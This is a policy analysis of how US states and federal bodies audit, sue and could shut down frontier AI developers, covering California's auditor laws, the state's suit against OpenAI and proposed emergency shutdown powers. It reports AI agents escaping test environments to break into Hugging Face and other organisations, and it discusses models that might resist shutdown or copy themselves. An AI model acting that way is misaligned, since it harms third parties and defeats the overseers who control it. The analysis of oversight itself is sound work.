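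AB 1405's penalties apply to auditors. The state can investigate an auditor after a complaint, remove it from the registry and refer it to the attorney general. The law also protects an auditor's employees who report their employer for breaking the rules. It doesn't protect employees who report something dangerous about the client, so it would not have helped someone at Irregular who wanted to tell the state about Gemini's break-ins.

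Registering auditors before requiring audits responds to an argument that industry groups had used against mandatory audits. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, said AI auditing lacked common standards, rules of professional conduct and enough auditors. In its analysis of SB 813, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection found that legislators had repeatedly proposed AI audit requirements, including one they removed from SB 53, but had enacted none. It concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for deciding who could audit and by what standards.

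The alternative is to require audits first and expect auditors to appear. According to an Assembly analysis reproduced by CalMatters, a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of hiring software created much of the existing AI auditing industry. That is encouraging, but auditors of hiring software mainly have to check for bias. Auditors of frontier developers would need much rarer skills, which new firms might take years to acquire.

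A registry also costs money. The Government Operations Agency estimated that an earlier version of AB 1405 would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). The law allows the agency to recover reasonable costs through registration fees. If only a few auditors register, those fees could be very high, and nonprofits would find them hardest to pay.

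### Illinois's annual audit

Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year, starting in 2028. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill that the Illinois legislature sent to the governor lets the developer choose the auditor, who must disclose any conflicts of interest and is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. METR had no such right when it investigated the Hugging Face incident, so this improves auditors' access.

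Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Financial auditors have such standards, but frontier AI auditors have barely begun to agree on theirs, so the requirement leaves a lot to the auditor's judgment.

The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has substantially complied with SB 315, and doesn't have to report whether its models are safe. Because the law requires each developer to follow its own safety framework, the auditor will largely be comparing the company's conduct with the commitments in that framework. The report must explain any material departures from the law and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have enough authority.

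The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can read the full report. The developer publishes a high-level summary on its website for the public. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. They may really want outside checks, but the bill also required fairly little of a company that already followed its framework.

### One weak framework under three systems

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in annual revenue publishes a safety framework that promises only "appropriate" testing. It then spends two days testing a new model's hacking skills and never checks whether the test environment is connected to the internet. The table compares how each law would apply to this case, with California's two laws listed separately.

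| | Duty to hire an auditor | What the auditor assesses | Who must receive the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary certification (SB 813) | None | Risks posed by the model, using the IVO's approved methods | Nobody outside the company |
| Registration (AB 1405) | None | Controls needed to comply with state law | The developer |
| Mandatory audit (Illinois SB 315) | Every year | Compliance with SB 315, including the developer's own framework, and internal controls | State officials can see the report; the public gets a summary |

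An IVO would be well placed to see that two days of testing was inadequate, because its job is to assess the risk itself. But this developer has little reason to hire one, since certification is voluntary and mostly attracts companies that expect to do well. Customers might eventually ask for certificates, and the Senate's analysts thought that the trust of customers and government buyers could be enough of a reward without immunity. Customer pressure works best when the customers are the people at risk, but Hugging Face was not a customer in the test that led to the break-in.

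Registration alone would do even less. If the developer did hire an auditor, AB 1405 would make it harder to choose one with an obvious conflict of interest, but the developer could keep the report private and ignore it.

The Illinois audit would at least take place, but the auditor might find that the company had substantially complied, because two days of testing is arguably "appropriate" and the framework promised nothing more. A good auditor could criticise the company's internal controls, and state officials would see the criticism. But unless the auditor could apply a minimum standard written by someone other than the company, vague frameworks would remain as safe for developers as they are under SB 53.

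### The executive order and the November proposals

Governor Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (September 18, 2026) brought forward some of California's deadlines.

| Step | Date in the law | Date in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Agency publishes criteria for IVOs | January 1, 2028 | May 1, 2027 |
| Agency opens the auditor registry | January 1, 2029 | December 1, 2027 |
| Auditors must register before doing covered audits | January 1, 2029 | No change |

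The order directs an agency to act sooner but doesn't change anyone else's duties, so auditors will have 13 months in which they can register but don't have to. Both new deadlines fall after Newsom leaves office, so his successor could withdraw the order, and the agency would then have until the dates set in the laws.

Newsom also asked the agency to consider requiring every large developer to have IVOs on site, and having outsiders verify the frameworks and risk assessments that SB 53 requires. The agency's recommendations, published on November 18, go further than either law. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. This would address both problems with the hypothetical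 developer, which would have to accept an auditor with a standard to apply. The testing requirement would also cover models that are still in testing, as the ones behind the 2026 break-ins were.

The agency also recommends that the state license auditors and have the power to revoke the licence of any that lacks sufficient independence or expertise, as CalMatters reported. Rif Saurous, a METR staff member, had told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers to keep getting work. Revoking a licence is a poor remedy for that. It would be hard to prove that an auditor had softened a report to please a client, and if California had only four qualified auditors, revoking one licence would remove a quarter of its auditing capacity. The state would also need milder penalties, such as a fine or a temporary suspension, as Ayres and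 Braithwaite's pyramid of sanctions suggests.

The state could deal with the pressure more directly by assigning auditors itself, as the researchers did in Gujarat. California's recommendation is only that the state "consider" doing so.

State assignment would also depart from regulatory markets, even though Hadfield was one of the four experts who advised on the recommendations. In the regulatory markets she proposed with Clark, companies choose their private regulators, and competition for customers is supposed to produce better methods. The state could keep some of that competition by giving more audits to the organisations whose earlier findings held up best when others repeated the tests. But the state would need enough expertise to judge the auditors' work, and the shortage of such expertise in government was one of Hadfield and Clark's main reasons for proposing private regulators.

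Another recommendation is to add a surcharge to auditors' fees to help pay for CalCompute, a planned public cloud computing service. The surcharge could raise useful money if audits were mandatory, but if they stayed voluntary, it would make developers even less likely to ask for one.

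## Public bodies that can investigate, punish or stop a developer

An auditor who finds an open internet connection in a test environment can't make the developer close it. That requires a public body with legal power over the company, and most public bodies that deal with frontier AI have only some of the powers they would need.

### Who can demand evidence, fine or halt a model

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces federal law against unfair and deceptive business practices. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, and the UK's AI Security Institute both test models for dangerous capabilities. The EU AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act. The table compares these four bodies with California's attorney general and New York's new office for frontier developers.

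| Body | Can it demand evidence? | Can it fine a developer? | Can it halt a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California attorney general | Yes, by subpoena | Through a court: up to $1 million per violation of SB 53, or $2,500 per violation of the Unfair Competition Law | Only by persuading a court to order it |
| New York's office in the Department of Financial Services | It oversees the reports that developers must file from January 2027 | No, but the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | No |
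| FTC | Yes, by a civil investigative demand, which works like a subpoena | Usually only if the company breaks an earlier order or a specific rule | Only through an order against an unlawful practice, or a settlement |
| CAISI | No | No | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | No | No | No |
| EU AI Office | Yes, including access to the model | Up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, it can require the developer to restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market |

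CAISI and the UK institute probably have more technical skill than any attorney general's office, but they test models only when developers agree. President Trump kept this voluntary approach in June 2026, when he signed an executive order that lets the federal government vet a model for national security risks for up to a month before release. Developers can decline, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns*.

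The EU AI Office has the fullest set of powers on paper. Under the AI Act's original timetable, it could not fine these developers until August 2026, so it has hardly had time to show how it will use its powers. The Act also mainly covers models that a company has put on the European market, so the office may not have authority over the main model in the Hugging Face break-in, which was unreleased.

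Attorneys general can act under general laws, which helps when a new law has gaps. Fifteen of them, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, told OpenAI on August 4 to keep everything relating to the break-in, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Sending such a letter takes almost no effort and makes it much riskier for a company to delete records later.

State attorneys general have limited technical expertise. In *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office stated that OpenAI had "released" an experimental model in July, but the company had been testing it internally. That may only be loose wording, but SB 53 treats a release very differently from a test. California Attorney General Rob Bonta seems to have anticipated this problem. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With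 New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) reported his plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". An office needs such expertise to tell which documents are missing from the thousands that a subpoena can bring in.

### California's suit against OpenAI

Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026. It was the first suit by a state over the year's cyberattacks, according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*, though at least eight states were already suing over harm from ChatGPT's conversations with users. The defendants are the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the business it controls.

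IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes the state's two claims. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning it harms or endangers a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues the potential harm outweighs any social value of unsafe testing.

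The deception claim looks easier to prove, because a court can compare OpenAI's public assurances with its records. According to CBS News, Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested models under strict controls and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. The nuisance claim is harder to support, because the known break-ins hurt a fairly small number of organisations and the state is relying largely on possible future incidents. Courts have disagreed about how far nuisance law extends. A California appeals court held paint companies liable in 2017 for promoting lead paint for use in homes, but Oklahoma's highest court rejected a nuisance case against an opioid maker in 2021.

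The suit does not appear to include a claim under SB 53. IBTimes UK, CBS News and the Associated Press all describe a case based on unfair competition and public nuisance. SB 53 could still come in indirectly, because breaking another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. But its high reporting threshold and focus on released models would have made it an awkward basis for this case. So California relied mainly on law that is not specific to AI when it took a frontier developer to court over the most serious incident of the year.

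Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. His office served a subpoena in September, according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, though IBTimes UK dates it to October. In the complaint, quoted in Johnson (2026), *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, the state says OpenAI responded with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The state also says OpenAI withheld details of "the full universe of incidents" it knew about.

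If that is true, the power to demand evidence is weaker in practice than it looks in a table. An attorney general can ask a court to enforce a subpoena, but that takes time. In a lawsuit, each side can require the other to hand over relevant documents, so the suit may partly be a way to get the evidence that the subpoena didn't produce.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem. He pointed to its technical and independent reports and its stronger safeguards, and said it would keep working with Bonta's office.

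OpenAI's objection to being singled out has no bearing on whether it broke the law, and Bonta may yet act against other developers. He said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. But suing a company over failures it disclosed creates a real problem, because it gives other companies a reason not to count theirs. The figure of 80 incidents that Bonta has cited comes from OpenAI's own disclosures to his office, IBTimes UK reports. The state can fix this only by penalising concealment more heavily than disclosed failures, so the obstruction allegation may matter more for other developers than the two main claims. No court has ruled on any of these allegations.

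### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

California and Delaware already had a power over OpenAI that no state has over Google or Meta. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab, and state attorneys general are responsible for making sure that charitable assets serve their charitable purpose. Because OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and based in San Francisco, the attorneys general of both states could complicate or even stop its plan to restructure as a for-profit company, according to The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025).

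Outside groups generally can't enforce a charity's purpose, so they lobbied officials who could. TechYes' *A new petition against OpenAI has been filed to the California AG* describes a 29-page petition in which nonprofit, labour and philanthropic leaders asked California Attorney General Rob Bonta to investigate OpenAI. They accused the company of abandoning its charitable obligations and letting private interests, particularly Microsoft, profit from something it had promised would be a public good.

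In September 2025, Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, wrote to OpenAI's board after reports linking ChatGPT to several deaths. Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter?* notes that they reminded the board that the restructuring plan "is subject to review". Bonta was less specific about what he wanted, telling The San Francisco Standard, "We leave it to them for the how."

Both attorneys general let OpenAI's restructuring go ahead in October 2025, with conditions. The nonprofit keeps control of the business and appoints its directors, who must put OpenAI's mission ahead of shareholders' returns when deciding safety and security questions. A safety and security committee of the nonprofit's board can require extra safeguards or halt a model's release. California's conditions are in a binding agreement, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI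 over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a report by Politico.

On paper, OpenAI's committee can halt a release, a power that hardly any outside body has. But its members are OpenAI's own directors, so it is an internal check. It also did not prevent the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during a test.

Critics wanted Bonta to reopen the deal even before the break-in. In May 2026, according to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups told him that evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman showed that the agreement hadn't protected the nonprofit's mission. By then Bonta was in a much weaker position. He could have withheld his approval before the restructuring, but afterwards he would probably have had to show that OpenAI had broken the agreement or misled him. The nonprofits'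 campaign helped to get conditions that no legislature had passed, but there was only one chance to impose them, and it existed only because OpenAI was founded as a nonprofit.

### Fines and injunctions

A fine deters a company that cares only about money when:

*chance of a penalty × size of the penalty > gain from the breach*

SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company subject to the law's heavier duties. The EU's maximum is at least 3% of annual revenue. If such a company skipped a required test to release a model early and earned an extra 1% of its annual revenue, its gain would exceed SB 53's maximum fine for one violation but not the EU's.

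| | Company with $500 million revenue | Company with $20 billion revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the breach | $5 million | $200 million |
| SB 53 maximum | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation |
| Violations needed to deter it, if the state always catches them | More than 5 | More than 200 |
| EU maximum | About $15 million | $600 million |
| Chance of the maximum fine needed to deter it | More than about 33% | More than 33% |

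SB 53's fine would hardly deter the larger company, even if the state caught every violation. The EU fine grows with the company, but to deter it, there must still be a one-in-three chance of the maximum penalty. That chance is hard to reach when Google's break-ins stayed out of public view for months. Fines usually also bring bad publicity and legal costs, so they deter more than the table suggests.

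The penalties in California's suit are hard to predict because a court can count violations in different ways. At $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, 80 incidents would cost the two OpenAI entities $400,000 in total. If the court instead counted each misleading communication that reached Californians, and found 100,000 of them, each defendant could owe $250 million. A California appeals court took roughly this approach in 2022, when it upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants.

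The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. This does not fully remove the financial incentive for misconduct, because a company that has to return its profits only half the time still profits on average. It is also hard to say how much OpenAI profited from testing a research model it never sold.

The injunction the state is seeking could matter far more than a fine. A court could forbid OpenAI to run hacking tests until someone outside the company confirms that the test environment is closed. If a product worth $50 million a week were delayed for as long as testing stopped, a month's halt would cost OpenAI around $200 million. The company couldn't resume testing early by paying a fine, because defying an injunction is contempt of court. The order would also change how OpenAI runs its next test, rather than mostly penalizing it for the last one.

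American authorities have used orders like this on technology companies before. A 2021 FTC settlement required Everalbum, which made a photo app, to delete facial recognition models it had built from users' pictures. The 2002 judgment in the federal antitrust case against Microsoft set up a committee of three technical experts who worked at the company and could read its source code. Their role resembled that of an embedded evaluator, except that a court enforced the arrangement and Microsoft couldn't remove them.

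Courts are slow, though. Four months passed between the Hugging Face break-in and the suit, and a final judgment could take years. A judge can issue a preliminary injunction much sooner, but only if the state shows it will probably win or at least has a serious case. The judge would also need to write conditions precise enough to enforce, even though this kind of testing changes every few months.

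### California's proposed shutdown power

Newsom wants officials to be able to act without waiting for slow courts. His administration published an 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on November 18, and he presented it in Washington as a template for federal rules, according to the L.A. Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026). The newspaper describes him as a likely presidential contender with a mixed record on AI regulation, so some scepticism about the timing is reasonable. The proposals still deserve attention because his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to pursue most of them.

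Besides its recommendations on auditors and incident reporting, the report would put the burden of proof on developers. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who supports the plan, explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that a company would have to show that it meets the state's standards. If it couldn't, a court could bar it from developing any more models until it complied.

Every large developer would also need a tested plan for shutting down its own models. An independent evaluator would check whether a model could resist the shutdown or copy itself elsewhere, and whether outsiders could get hold of the controls. The state would step in only if the developer failed to act. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* gives the main terms:

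- Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control.
- The order would take effect at once, and the developer could challenge it in court and ask for a temporary injunction against it.
- Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and lift the order once the danger had passed.
- The Office of Emergency Services would investigate after each order and update its safety guidance.

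This power probably would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI connected it with its own agents only after Hugging Face had disclosed it. California officials could not have ordered the shutdown of a model that had not yet been identified. The power would be more useful against a danger that continues after people know about it, such as a training run that a developer refuses to stop despite an evaluator's warning.

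It would also do little about a model that has already left the developer's computers. The report acknowledges that models on independent outside servers would be hard to disable, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. Companies such as Meta publish some models for anyone to download, and Meta could not recall every copy even if ordered to.

The most unusual proposal addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. The worry is that a company could lose track of what its systems are building if people no longer do most of the work. Developers would report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including how much goes to AI systems doing AI research, and the state could cap that share if it judged the risk unacceptable.

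A cap on the share of processors used for automated research would let the total grow as a company expands. Under a 20% limit, a company with 100,000 processors could devote 20,000 to such research, and if it expanded to 300,000, it could devote 60,000. A limit on the absolute amount would avoid that but would need frequent revision. Wiblin points out that a company could also relabel AI research as something else unless the law defines it carefully. A cap might also hold back automated safety research, which uses the same computers. When Becerra welcomed the report, he mentioned the standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown power, but not the cap.

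None of this is law, and a bill that passes in 2027 would ordinarily take effect in January 2028. An urgency clause would bring that date forward but needs two-thirds of both chambers. Democrats hold that many seats, but the strongest provisions might not get that many votes. The governor could instead call a special session, and a bill passed there by a simple majority would take effect about three months after the session ended. Wiblin wants the faster routes because he thinks full recursive self-improvement could begin as early as the summer of 2027. That forecast is highly uncertain, but the argument for having the power ready before an emergency doesn't depend on it.

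### Washington's suspension of two Anthropic models

The federal government has already forced a developer to withdraw models, without a law written for that purpose. On June 12, 2026, days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the government ordered it to cut off every foreign national's access to that model and to the more powerful Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees, according to Mint's *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5*. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to be sure of complying.

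The government seems to have been concerned about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards on cybersecurity tasks. According to *US Govt Orders Anthropic To Suspend Foreign Access*, Anthropic examined a demonstration and said it exposed only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. The Commerce Department had lifted the controls by July 1. Zafar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that the department had never explained the controls.

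The order's legal basis was export control, and National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls it the first known use of those powers against a particular frontier model. Anthropic's statement mentioned only "national security authorities", and press accounts name no statute. The most likely one is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which the Commerce Department restricts exports of sensitive technology. The department's rules under that Act can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export, which matches the order's unusual reach. If the order relied on that Act, Anthropic had little chance of a normal court challenge, because the Act exempts most such decisions from the usual judicial review of federal agencies.

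Export law gave the government a quick way to act, but it regulates who may have a technology rather than whether the technology is safe. If Anthropic had been able to check its customers' nationality, an order limited to foreigners would have left a dangerous model available to about 300 million Americans. Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe models, but said that the process should be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" and that this one did not meet that standard.

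### The case against emergency powers

The June order is the best argument against giving officials this kind of power. Officials withdrew a widely used product on a Friday evening, gave no detailed reasons and restored it within three weeks without saying what had changed. Zafar links the restrictions to an earlier Pentagon decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. Without published reasons, nobody can rule out that the order was a punishment, though the link doesn't prove it. A future governor could misuse a Californian shutdown power in the same way, but California's proposal is much better on this point because a court would review a shutdown order and a statute would set the standard.

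Officials could also make honest mistakes. Suppose shutting down a popular model would cost its users and developer $500 million, and the feared catastrophe would cost $10 billion. A shutdown is worthwhile on average only if the chance of catastrophe is above 5%. If officials could remove the same danger for $20 million by cutting off the model's agents from the internet, that would be worthwhile at any chance above 0.2%. It therefore matters a great deal that officials choose the least restrictive measure that works, and they would need enough technical knowledge to know the alternatives.

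Wiblin thinks companies that sued would probably argue that the law violated free speech, reached beyond California's borders or denied them due process. Due process seems the most natural argument against an order that takes effect before a hearing. Governments sometimes close unsafe premises before holding a hearing, but a court might want strong evidence of urgency.

The opposite danger is that the state would be too afraid to use the power. California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, according to the L.A. Times, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Officials who know this might hesitate to shut down one of those companies' main products. Public bodies can therefore lack independence too, even if no company pays them directly.

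### Hearings, a spending rule and a proposed commission

Legislators can question developers without waiting for a new law. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the disclosure of safety incidents is on their list of subjects to investigate. Senator Ed Markey has joked about how many subpoenas there will be. Committees can issue subpoenas without the president's signature, so they have some power even while he can veto their bills.

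Congressional committees would struggle to enforce a subpoena. The Justice Department decides whether to prosecute someone who defies Congress, and it belongs to an administration that prefers voluntary arrangements with AI companies. Congress can go to court itself, but that is slow. It also hasn't settled who would lead AI oversight, since some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special AI panel to protect their jurisdiction. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess the causes of incidents. A caucus is an informal group without subpoena power, so it will depend on what companies and officials choose to tell it.

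Hearings can be useful even without subpoenas. Johnson reported that METR told Congress many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing. Safety frameworks can leave this sort of practice vague. But a hearing lasts a few hours, and a legislature can't fine a company for a bad answer, so its main sanction is to pass a new law.

California State Senator Josh Becker has proposed a Frontier AI Safety Act. It would require major developers to devote a set percentage of their research to safety, publish the amount and have someone independent verify it, according to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI*. Becker also held a two-day forum with experts about what safety research is missing.

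Requiring developers to spend a set share of their research budget on safety would give auditors a number to check, which a requirement for "appropriate" testing does not. But it is hard to define what counts as safety spending. If the rule were 10%, a company that spent $2 billion on research would have to spend $200 million on safety, and it could reach that total by counting the engineers who make its chatbot more reliable as safety staff. Spending is also a poor measure of results, because a company could pay for excellent research and ignore the findings. Becker's bill would probably do more to fund safety research than to hold developers to account.

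In January, the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) described a proposed ballot measure that would have gone much further than anything California's legislature has passed. Under the measure, a seven-member California AI Safety Commission would have certified each frontier company's protection plan every year and could have revoked the certificate. The commission could also have delayed some increases in a system's capabilities, conducted audits and issued emergency orders against imminent catastrophe.

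The commission could also have imposed much larger penalties, fining a company up to 20% of its revenue from California. For a company that earns a tenth of its revenue there, the maximum fine would be 2% of total revenue, which is close to the EU's ceiling and at least ten times SB 53's maximum. Executives could have faced personal fines of up to $1 million for each knowing violation, and prison for the worst conduct. Some private individuals and organisations could have sued companies that broke the rules, which the Midas Project could not do under SB 53.

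The analyst expected the commission to cost tens of millions of dollars a year. The companies would have paid for it through fees, penalties and an annual charge of up to 0.5% of their Californian revenue. The analyst also warned that developers might change where they do research or invest in response, which could reduce the state's tax revenue.

The measure does not appear to have become law. Two weeks after the November election, UA.News reported that California had no authority to shut down a model immediately, and Newsom's report included a request that the legislature create that authority. The request would have made little sense if voters had just approved a commission with emergency powers.

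## What nonprofits do in state legislatures

California legislators can't act on Newsom's November proposals until someone drafts the bills, and in California a nonprofit often does the drafting. Moses hoped that several people were already drafting minimum safety requirements for new models, but he didn't know who they were.

### Why legislators need help

State legislators have little time and few staff for the number of bills they handle. Texas's regular session lasts at most 140 days every two years, and New York's usually ends in June. California's legislature meets for most of the year, but its 120 members typically introduce more than 2,000 bills a year. Members can serve only 12 years in total, so few become experts in a technical subject. The aide who handles AI may also handle housing and water.

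The work also increases near the end of the session. In August 2025, SB 53 was one of about 260 bills before the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which decides in private which bills advance, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Legislators rewrote SB 53 on September 5, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection heard it on September 11. In a 29-page analysis prepared by one staff member, the committee (2025) warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions on the new text.

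MultiState's *California’s Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* (2025) counted SB 53 among 11 AI bills that legislators sent to Newsom that year. A year later, legislators passed dozens of AI and privacy bills on the last day of the session alone, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026), and Newsom had 30 days to decide on them.

### Lobbying as a subsidy

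Outside groups can supply the labour that legislators lack. In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, Hall and Deardorff (2006) argue that most lobbying is a subsidy of this kind, a matching grant of policy information, political intelligence and labour to legislators who already share the group's aims.

Hall and Deardorff's theory competes with two older ones. In the first, lobbyists buy votes, usually with campaign contributions. Hall and Deardorff point out that the evidence for vote-buying is mixed and the sums are oddly small. One careful study estimated that farm groups won votes on the 1985 farm bill with only $180 in extra contributions. Vote-buying also can't explain why legislators give so much access to think tanks and public interest groups that have no money or votes to offer.

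The second theory, that lobbyists persuade legislators by giving them information, fits poorly with what lobbyists do. Studies have repeatedly found that they spend most of their effort on allies and seldom lobby the undecided, whom they should focus on if persuasion were their main purpose. They also supply far more detail than anyone needs to vote yes or no.

Helping allies makes sense if legislators are mainly short of time. A legislator's office with 1,000 hours to spend might give 400 to AI and 600 to housing. If a nonprofit offers an hour of its own work for every hour the office puts into AI, the office can get 800 hours of work on AI without giving up any on housing. The same offer to a legislator who would spend only 10 hours on AI would add only 10 more. The first legislator might respond by moving 100 hours from AI to housing, but would still get 600 hours of work on AI instead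 of 400, without anyone having changed their opinion.

Hall and Deardorff accept that lobbyists sometimes try to change minds, though they think the conditions for it are fairly uncommon. They were writing about Congress, but if they are right, subsidies should matter even more in state legislatures, where most members have less staff.

A subsidy can distort politics even when nobody takes a bribe. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig makes this objection, according to a summary by Matt Yglesias quoted in Marginal Revolution's *A model of political corruption* (2011). Legislators take office caring about several issues but get help with only some of them, so they drift towards the ones that people with money also care about. Similarly, a legislator who worries equally about AI and rural hospitals may do more about AI because a nonprofit has offered to draft the bill.

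### From an idea to the governor's desk

This help is unusually easy to see in California, where committee analyses name a bill's sponsors. Many kinds of organisation act as sponsors. Mondaq reported that the California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored a 2026 law limiting employers' use of automated decisions. Associations of counties and cities sponsored a bill the same year to give agencies more time to answer public records requests.

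The San Jose Mercury News found that in the 2007–08 session, outside groups sponsored about 39% of the bills introduced and about 60% of those that became law. A sponsored bill was therefore more than twice as likely to become law as one without a sponsor. These figures are nearly 20 years old, and they don't measure how much the sponsors' help achieved, because some of the difference probably comes from sponsors choosing promising bills and experienced authors.

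A sponsor first has to find a legislator to be the bill's author. The ideal author already cares about the subject and has time for another difficult bill. Wiener, whose San Francisco district is at the centre of the AI industry, was an obvious choice. Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53 with him, so they didn't have to find another author after the first bill failed.

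The sponsor then proposes wording, and the legislature's lawyers put it into legal form. Small choices at this stage can decide whom a law covers, so technical advice is valuable. For example, Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project explained to the San Francisco Public Press that the theft of a model's weights is dangerous even before anyone gets hurt, because a thief with full control of the model can train away its safeguards. A legislator who didn't know that might easily agree to require reports of thefts only after an injury, as SB 53 eventually did.

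Sponsors supply witnesses and evidence at committee hearings. *California lawmaker rolls back new public records barriers after fierce opposition* (Wolffe, 2026) describes a lobbyist for the counties presenting a survey in which records requests had risen by nearly 50% in three years. The survey was useful, but it came from a group that wanted the bill, and legislators have little chance to check such figures at a short hearing.

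Sponsors also recruit supporters. A broad coalition shows legislators that voting for a bill will please people they already know. The committee's September 2025 analysis lists 56 registered supporters of SB 53, though three of the entries are versions of Encode's name. They include AI safety groups, labour unions, the University of California, and Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology. The university had a practical reason to support the bill, because CalCompute, the planned public computing service, would be based there if possible.

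Negotiation usually means giving something up so that opponents stop fighting. The public records bill's author removed high fees and a rule about "malicious intent", and the First Amendment Coalition and the American Civil Liberties Union's California lobbying arm went from opposed to neutral. Dozens of other groups stayed opposed. A sponsor then has to judge whether the weaker bill is still worth passing. It can withdraw its support, but the author makes the final decision on the text.

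Once both chambers pass a bill, its sponsors lobby the governor. In 2025, Encode helped lead a coalition of more than 20 technology and youth safety groups that wrote to Governor Newsom in support of SB 53, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Their letter compared AI with social media and argued that early guardrails on social media would have protected children. The comparison was a clever one to put to a governor, because far more voters worry about their children's phone use than about stolen model weights.

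Nonprofits can continue this work after a bill becomes law. Hall and Miler extend the subsidy theory to legislators' oversight of agencies, which also takes time and expertise. For instance, a nonprofit could help a legislator question the Office of Emergency Services about how it handles incident reports.

### How much lobbying tax law allows

Federal tax law limits how much of this work a charity can do. A 501(c)(3) organisation, named after a section of the tax code, can receive tax-deductible donations but can't support or oppose candidates. It can lobby, as long as lobbying isn't a "substantial part" of its activities. That phrase is vague, so Congress lets most charities choose limits in dollars instead, under section 501(h).

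A charity that spends $2 million a year on its charitable purposes would calculate its limit as follows.

| Part of annual spending | Share it may spend on lobbying | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| Last $500,000 | 5% | $25,000 |
| Total | | $250,000 |

A charity with a $250,000 lobbying limit may spend up to a quarter of it, or $62,500, on grassroots lobbying, which means urging the public to contact legislators about a bill. If it spends the full $62,500, it has $187,500 left for direct lobbying, such as asking legislators or the governor to support the bill. If it spent $290,000 on lobbying, it would pay a 25% tax on the extra $40,000, or $10,000. If it regularly spent more than one and a half times its limit, it could lose its tax exemption.

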